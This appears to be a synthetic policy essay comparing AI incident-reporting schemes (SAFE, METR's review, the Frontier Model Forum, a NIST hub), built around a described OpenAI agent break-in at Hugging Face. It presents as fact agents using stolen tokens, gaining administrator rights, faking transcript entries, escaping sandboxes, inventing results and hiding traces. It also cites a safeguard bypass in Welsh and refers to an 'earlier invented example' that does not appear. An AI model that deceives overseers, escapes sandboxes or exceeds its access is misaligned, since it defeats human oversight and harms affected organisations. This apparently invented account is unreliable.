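Some of the deadlines have exceptions, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The table applies the timetable to the Hugging Face break-in, counting from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in.

| Deadline | What the member does | Date in the OpenAI case |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Tells the affected organisations | July 20 |
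| 72 hours | Tells customers about any credible exposure of their data | July 23 |
| Four business days | Sends SAFE a confidential report | July 24 |
| 30 days | Publishes a preliminary report, subject to security, legal and investigative limits | August 19 |
| 90 days | Gives an update on repairs | October 18 |

OpenAI roughly kept to this timetable without belonging to SAFE. It published its full report a week after the 30-day deadline, but its statement of July 21 might have counted as the preliminary report.

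SAFE could have made more difference before the break-in. It would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face, as soon as OpenAI noticed, that its agents had used exposed login tokens in May. The intrusion OpenAI found on July 5 was in its own systems, so it would have been reportable only as a near miss. If it counted as one, the confidential report would have been due on July 9, two days before the agents got into Hugging Face. Both deadlines depend on someone recognising what had happened, which OpenAI's staff failed to do.

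Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs gives the best argument for a new reporting channel in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). When researchers find a flaw in ordinary software, they tell the maker, which issues a patch, and the flaw gets a public reference number. But when an agent uses access it shouldn't have, there may be nothing to patch. Krell expects near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that tries to cross a boundary and fails never makes the news.

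### Who would hold the reports

SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, which neither regulates pilots nor competes with airlines. The draft calls for independent governance that no single vendor controls, and governments could take part only as "non-controlling observers". Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, objects in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* that the draft includes no international public institution. Accascina thinks whoever runs the exchange will end up defining what counts as an AI incident, and that outsiders will be much harder to bring in once those habits have formed.

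The alliance grew from about two dozen members on July 27 to more than 120 on August 4. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined. Incidents at two of these companies had prompted SAFE. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* lists Amazon as a new member, and both Nvidia and Amazon build their own models.

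Competition is one possible reason that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were absent. They mostly sell access to closed models, while the website of the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* campaign calls open models "foundational to secure AI". If they joined, they would be reporting their failures to an organisation that promotes alternatives to their products. But the alliance was only a week old, and companies' lawyers rarely approve such decisions that quickly.

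In early September, the alliance's website still listed SAFE as a request for comments, so the exchange was only a proposal at that point.

### Flight recorders without immunity

Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that the programme follows aviation's example. An agent's harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, would serve as the flight recorder. For this to work, the agent must not be able to alter the records. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in found faked entries in some transcripts, and in October METR warned that AI systems had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

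Even an accurate recording can create legal risk for the company that keeps it. TinyFish's *Flight recorders without immunity* points out that SAFE offers no legal safe harbor, and that under the draft "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights". A plaintiff could demand the records the company had preserved for the exchange.

This objection is stronger for near misses than for serious incidents. After a serious incident, a company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve the evidence anyway. A near miss has no victim to sue, but if the same fault hurt someone a year later, the report would be evidence of what the company knew. A developer's lawyer might reasonably advise against writing a near-miss report, which is the kind Krell most wants the exchange to collect.

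Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. Security staff often share information about attackers, but it is much easier to discuss an attack by somebody else than one by your own agent. Soriano was also describing companies that had not yet reported anything.

Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, argues in Mitiga's *On-Demand Videos & Webinars* that SAFE can work only as a way of learning. Parnes thinks disclosure rules, such as the US Securities and Exchange Commission's four-day deadline, encourage companies to share the minimum. SAFE also has a four-day deadline, and it calls for a public report within a month. It is therefore a disclosure rule as well as a confidential channel, and members may write their first report with the public one in mind.

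### Four developers open up to one evaluator

METR has already tried a different arrangement, in which developers shared information confidentially with a single outside evaluator. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress.

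METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four companies. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but could not veto it, an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements. METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

METR mainly examined whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not make it withstand a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months. Its *Progress Report* (2026) adds that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew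 of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

Some of the evidence came from incidents that the companies had reported to METR privately, and some came from published documents and METR's own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* counts 44 incidents in the report, including escapes from sandboxes, invented results and attempts to hide the traces. That total doesn't show how much the private reports added, but these reports are evidence that competing developers will tell an outsider about failures when they control what the outsider can repeat.

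METR published the report in May. OpenAI had taken part in the review and received a private report, yet in June its on-call staff still thought the test could continue. They may never have seen the private report, and it may have contained nothing specific enough to help them. By early July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator rights in one of the company's internal systems, an outcome much like the small rogue deployment METR had described. Even when a developer is candid with an evaluator, the evaluator's warning may not reach the staff who run the developer's tests.

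### The price of the companies' cooperation

Any company could leave the review without explanation at any time before it approved its disclosures, and METR would not have announced the departure. A company that disliked its private report could therefore have dropped out, leaving readers to see only those that stayed. METR lists Amazon among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments, but Amazon isn't one of the four in the report. The Amazon pilot was probably a separate project, but outsiders couldn't distinguish that from a silent exit.

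The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgment. It also removed some details that supported its main claims without noting each one.

METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because it wanted to keep good relations with the companies. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which probably made them more willing to take part because none had to fear looking worse than a rival. However, peer review in experimentalist governance works by comparing results. Readers learn that monitoring varied in quality, but they can't use the report to choose the developer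 with the best monitoring.

The evaluator also has to keep developers' secrets safe. METR holds confidential information from several competing developers, so a break-in could expose more than one company's secrets. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Investigating causes and informing the public

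In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, METR proposed that developers keep systematic records of such incidents and have outsiders lead, or at least closely review, investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder, investigators would need enough access to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. In the most thorough version, the developer would remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappeared.

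METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI, and their remit excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training. A narrower first study can give the public basic facts sooner, as theirs did. But to prevent a recurrence, a developer needs to know which part of the training caused the problem. Its rivals need to know too, because they may be training their models in a similar way.

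METR has also proposed that developers disclose more about their training methods and unreleased models. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises the proposal as a tiered system, with some information going only to governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR concedes that disclosure could leak competitive information and discourage developers from looking for risks. Tiered disclosure addresses the leaks but does much less to keep developers looking for risks they would rather not know about.

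### An agreement between rivals

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, has the only scheme in which the companies tell each other. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about safety. The Frontier Model Forum has begun with six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information of three kinds:

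- flaws that someone could exploit, such as a way to get past a model's safeguards
- threats, such as a group trying to steal or tamper with a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill at hacking or at designing biological weapons.

The Welsh filter fits the first item. If developers A, B and C all belonged to the forum, A could warn the others without customers or newspapers finding out. For this failure, the agreement does more than any of the state reporting laws.

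The agreement also allows members to use the information only to make AI safer and more secure, such as by improving safeguards, tests, monitoring and safety research. So B's sales staff could not quote A's disclosure to a customer. On a natural reading, OpenAI also could not cite a failure it had learned of this way as grounds for relaxing its own requirements under its adjustment clause.

Sharing is voluntary, so each member can benefit while contributing little. The forum has only six members, so a company that never contributes might attract suspicion, which is some protection. The forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but its May 2026 brief gives no examples, and outsiders can't judge how serious the shared failures were.

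The same brief gives several reasons why sharing breaks down, besides fear of penalties, lawsuits and rivals. Companies may be unsure what the law lets them share. If a scheme's purpose is vague, members may send so much that recipients can't find what matters, or fail to tell the one group that needs to know. Sharing can also trigger a legal duty to report. In New York and Illinois, the start of the reporting deadline will depend on what a developer knew, so a message to five rivals would be good evidence that the deadline period had begun.

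The forum concludes that near misses should mostly be reported through voluntary channels and that reporting laws should cover only precisely defined incidents. The forum is right that overly broad laws could overwhelm officials with trivial reports. But its members would also benefit from the narrower legal duty, and their voluntary channel is closed to the public. If lawmakers took this advice and did nothing else, outsiders would learn about near misses only when a developer chose to publish them.

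### A federal hub

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes a voluntary national hub where companies, researchers and members of the public could report AI incidents and hazards. The hub would be part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and has no enforcement powers. People filing reports could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. The form would allow a lot of detail but require very little. The hub would cost an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year.

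The hub might give contributors earlier or fuller access to its data. A company could refuse to share a redacted version of its report, but it would lose that advantage. This would give developers a reason to take part that SAFE does not offer, although a company with a bad enough failure would still do better to refuse and go without the data.

NIST's independence is less secure than NASA's was. The hub's staff could pass reports to the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, and the proposal includes only unspecified "steps" to limit retribution against companies that came forward. NIST is also part of the Commerce Department, and all three major AI bills now before Congress would place a new regulator in that department.

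Safe harbors, by contrast, protect independent researchers. A researcher who tries to make a model misbehave may break the developer's terms of use, and could lose their account or be sued. Under a safe harbor, the developer promises not to punish research done in good faith and reported responsibly. This makes it easier for outsiders to find faults, so the developer takes a greater risk by staying quiet about them. If researchers had been free to test A's filter in Welsh, A would have had less reason to expect the fault to stay secret. But outside researchers usually have access only to released models, so they would not have found the message board inside OpenAI.

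### Which costs each scheme removes

| | SAFE exchange | METR's review | Frontier Model Forum | Proposed federal hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Members, including developers and users of AI agents | Four developers | Six developers | Anyone |
| Who receives the details | An industry exchange | METR | The other members | NIST staff |
| What is shielded | The first report | Whatever the company redacts | Shared failures, from everyone outside | The reporter's identity and sensitive details |
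| What becomes public | Preliminary reports and recommendations | Overall findings and approved details | General resources and updates | Some data, often in less detail |
| What happens to those who stay out | They face no penalty | They face no penalty, and the public may not know they withdrew | They don't receive what members share | They may get later or less complete data |

In the earlier invented example, reporting a failure cost a developer 100, a failure that others uncovered cost it 300, and a safe harbor halved the cost of reporting. Suppose the 100 consists of 50 in legal trouble, which the safe harbor removes, 40 in lost business, and 10 in staff time. Perfect confidentiality would remove the lost business but not the legal trouble.

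| Protection | Cost of reporting | Silence pays if the chance of discovery is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0.33 |
| Confidentiality only | 60 | 0.20 |
| Safe harbor only | 50 | 0.17 |
| Both | 10 | 0.03 |

A developer that stays silent about a near miss with a one-in-ten chance of discovery loses 30 on average. It reports the near miss only if it has both protections. Pilots have both, within limits, but none of the schemes for AI developers offers both.

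SAFE would keep a report from customers and rivals for about a month, after which the developer could lose business. METR's review let companies keep their private reports from rivals and the public for as long as they liked, but a court could still order a company to hand its report over. The forum shares failures with rivals but not customers, so it depends on members obeying the limits on how they use the information. The hub would hide the reporter's name, which offers less protection in such a small industry.

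None of these schemes spares a developer the time and money needed to fix the problem. If a repair delays a launch by a month, rivals gain a month, even if few people know the reason for the delay.

### Keeping failures from the people at risk

Accascina asks of SAFE, "Safe for whom?" A company might withhold a finding because attackers could use it or because it is embarrassing, and either decision can look like caution. Accascina proposes keeping reports confidential while making the lessons public, with narrow exceptions that expire and that someone other than the company can review. The company could correct errors and point out dangers, but would not decide alone what was safe to publish.

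SAFE partly answers this objection by requiring members to tell the affected organisations first. The Philadelphia police did not hear about Claude's false tip for 81 days, mostly because Anthropic hadn't noticed it, and prompt notice is worth having even when the public learns nothing. But it reaches only those a failure has already affected, not those the same fault may affect later.

Cotra raises a different problem that applies equally to METR's review and SAFE. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A confidential audit works well when everyone agrees what the auditor should check, as with a company's accounts. But AI evaluators are still working out what to look for, and other scientists can't correct their methods without seeing the evidence.

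Justin Philip Flores raises another difficulty in a comment on Accascina's article. Flores observes that air traffic controllers can see a plane go astray without anyone reporting it, while the public knew nothing about the recent AI incidents until the companies disclosed them. Flores asks what SAFE could offer without that kind of visibility. Accascina replies that it would at least create a common record. That benefit is modest, and a record based only on voluntary reports would favour the companies that report least.

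### Excusing negligence

Flores also thinks that, after weeks of news about escaped agents, lawmakers would find it hard to offer AI companies the immunity that pilots get. A company that ignored two alerts and then reported the failure has a weaker claim to leniency than a pilot who misheard an instruction.

Whether immunity would leave Hugging Face without compensation depends on what the immunity covers. A law could bar regulators and courts from using the report itself as evidence, but let them prove the same facts from other sources. It could go further and waive fines for honest mistakes. A third option, barring victims from suing, is the only one that would leave Hugging Face without compensation, and a reporting scheme doesn't need it.

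Protecting only the report, and not the underlying records, would remove some of the legal risk, because a developer could describe a near miss without giving its critics an admission to use against it. This would do little for a developer whose logs are already enough to prove the case, but that developer is also less likely to keep the failure secret. Lawmakers could deny the protection for deliberate violations, late reports and failures the company had already been told about. The last exclusion would give managers a reason to avoid hearing warnings, so it would need careful drafting.

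### Antitrust

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to exchange information that could help them coordinate prices or hold back products. Learning that a rival's filter fails in Welsh would not help a developer do either. The risk grows as the information gets closer to business plans. If six developers told each other that they had paused training because their models were too dangerous, and all six then released their next models later than planned, a customer or regulator might call that an agreement to limit supply.

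The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its legal and technical arrangements to comply with antitrust law, and its narrow categories of shared information and limits on the use of that information serve that purpose. An intermediary such as METR reduces the antitrust risk further, since it can tell every developer about a fault without revealing who had it or how it affected a launch date. American companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. A developer that cites antitrust law as its reason for not telling rivals about a broken safeguard should be able to show that it asked the department about doing so.
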